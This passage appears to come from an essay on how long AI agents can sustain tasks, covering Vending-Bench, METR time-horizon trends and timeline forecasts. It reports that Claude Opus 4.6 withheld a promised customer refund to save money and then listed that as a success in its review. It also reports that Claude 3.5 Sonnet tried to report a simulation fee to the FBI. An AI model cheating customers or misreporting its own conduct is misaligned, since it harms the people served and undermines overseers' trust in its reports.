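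Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, while a person finished with $844 in a single run of the simulation. But the model's worst run lost money, and every model tested had runs that failed badly. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. An agent would assume that goods had arrived, try to stock the machine too early, and treat the failure as a crisis instead of waiting. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, found that the simulation was still charging the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Agents rarely recovered from such episodes.

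Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when an agent's context window filled and when its run derailed. This is evidence against the explanation that the agents forgot what they had been doing once their windows were full, but only moderate evidence, since an agent might lose an important fact long after its window first fills. The pattern looks more like self-conditioning, in which one false belief in the context leads to further errors, although Backlund and Petersson didn't plant errors to test this.

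Vending-Bench shows that models can write fluently and still act incompetently. The models wrote good emails to suppliers and the FBI, and a test of next-token prediction on business correspondence would have given no warning of the collapse. The benchmark doesn't show that these models had low excess loss, because their developers haven't published that figure.

Later models were much steadier. Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro ended the year with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ended it with about $8,000. Both models stayed in business for the year but made far less than the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

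Opus 4.6 also failed in a different way. It promised a customer a refund, withheld it to save money, and later listed avoiding refunds among its successes in its review of the year. The agent kept to its goal for a whole year, which the earlier models couldn't do, but partly by cheating people. This resembles Christiano's worry about training on results.

### Long tasks in real work

A simulated business can be easier or harder than a real job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gave figures for the company's own research. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models. So an agent's chance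 of success depends on the kind of work as well as its length.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what agents can do at work. At 80 percent reliability, the time horizons he extrapolates from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Part of the gap may come from this conversion.

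A pure half-life also fits OpenAI's figures badly. An agent that is 80 percent reliable at 12 minutes would have a half-life of 37 minutes and complete only 3 or 4 percent of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's figure is 46 percent. The fit is much better if one task in six is impossible for the agent at any length, perhaps because it lacks permission to use some system or nobody has told it what the task is for, and the others follow a half-life of 3.4 hours. The agent would then complete 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 45 percent of three-hour tasks. This is only one way to fit two numbers, but it shows how an 80 percent horizon can be very short even when reliability falls slowly with task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

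METR's tasks avoid most such problems because they come with complete instructions and are scored automatically. METR calls them "cleaner" than most paid work, and reports that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks in the November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

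Neither of those tasks is especially long. The models struggled to judge what is worth doing or what makes an argument good, and nobody can check those judgments automatically. This fits Ord's suggestion that later training supplies agency one area at a time. So does the failure of six leading models to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Forecasters have used three different quantities that people call a horizon, and a long one in one sense needn't be long in another.

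Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system. The estimate depends on effective horizon length, which is the amount of experience needed, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model improved it. For next-token prediction this is about one token, which Cotra treated as roughly a second of thought. For a model that learns only from whether a company it runs makes a profit, it could be years. In Cotra's model, training compute grows in proportion to this length, so going from one second to one day multiplies the compute required by 86,400.

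The other two are the amount of text an expert needs to identify a model, in the Direct Approach, and METR's length of task. The three can be compared on a scientific paper of 5,600 tokens that reports three months of work:

| Quantity | Length for this paper |
|---|---|
| Cotra's effective horizon | About a second if the model learns by predicting each token of such papers, or three months if it learns only from whether whole projects succeed |
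| Text length in the Direct Approach | 5,600 tokens |
| METR's time horizon | Three months |

Cotra's horizon describes how a model learns, whereas METR's measures what it can do after training. In 2020 it was unclear whether a model would have to train on long tasks to do them. If week-long tasks had required an effective horizon of a working week, or 144,000 seconds, the leading models would have cost about 144,000 times as much to train as next-token prediction with the same number of examples, which no developer could have afforded. The models evidently learned most of what they needed from much shorter feedback. This favours Christiano's view that a system trained on short tasks can learn about long ones, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction alone was enough, because these models also went through reinforcement learning.

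### From loss to measured tasks

After METR published measurements of task length, forecasters could extrapolate from those instead of using the Direct Approach, without considering loss, the ideal judge or the slowdown.

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, calls METR's trend in coding tasks a good starting point for a forecast. In its later model, the group used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, an "Automated Coder" would need. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

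In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about automated coding. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. With a fixed doubling time of four months, the lower horizon requirement by itself brings the date forward by only about six months.

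By August the group had become less satisfied with this method, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon should take less effort than the last, which leads to very different dates. The group added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

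The November forecast relied mainly on a measurement of research progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

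Each change brought the evidence closer to what the forecasters wanted to predict, but made it harder for others to check. Anyone can recalculate a forecast from a published scaling law, and METR has released most of the data behind its trend. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

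### What made the tasks longer

The growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete could have come from lower pretraining loss, reinforcement learning or better scaffolds. Kwa and colleagues attribute it mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools, but any of the three causes could have produced these improvements.

Lower loss is very unlikely to fully explain why agents can now complete longer tasks, because under the Chinchilla law the excess loss falls far more slowly than task length has grown. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that task length has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

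The same article expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. A developer can increase spending on reinforcement learning tenfold without much increasing the total budget while that share is small, but once it reaches half, the spending can grow only about as fast as the budget does. The rate reported in November 2026 was a doubling every 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year, so the slowdown hadn't yet appeared in the overall trend.

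Reinforcement learning is a likely cause, since growth accelerated as developers scaled it up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reports that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 over the longer term. But the effect was smaller than he had thought possible. He had considered it plausible that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring horizons of eight hours by August 2025, and GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

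*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on questions that it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT). The post's rough estimate of its 50 percent horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, but this figure is uncertain because the model could do nearly all the tasks. A working week is 60 to 160 times as long. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that reasoning and tools account for much of what current agents can do.

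We can't attribute the remaining 15 to 40 minutes to pretraining, because reinforcement learning changes the same parameters that produce the immediate answers. An earlier study, which used the same method on data up to April 2026, projected that horizons without reasoning would pass seven minutes only by 2028. An outside test can't show which stage of training made the model so much better at answering without reasoning.

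METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of tasks and uses one that suits the model. This is a sensible way to find out what an agent can do, but scaffolds have changed along with the models, so the trend may reflect better software around the model as well as better training.

Public data can't separate the three causes because they changed together and developers keep most of the details secret, usually including the pretraining loss of their leading models and the amount of reinforcement learning. METR measures only the finished system, so its results don't show how much each cause contributed.

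A developer could learn much more by testing the same base model with and without reinforcement learning, in both an old scaffold and a new one. Even then, there might be no single correct way to divide the improvement between the two. Suppose an agent's horizon is one hour to begin with, still one hour with only a better scaffold, four hours with only reinforcement learning, and 16 hours with both. The scaffold seems to contribute nothing if it is added first, but it quadruples the horizon if it is added after reinforcement learning. AutoGPT's failure is consistent with such an interaction, since the scaffold came before the reinforcement learning.
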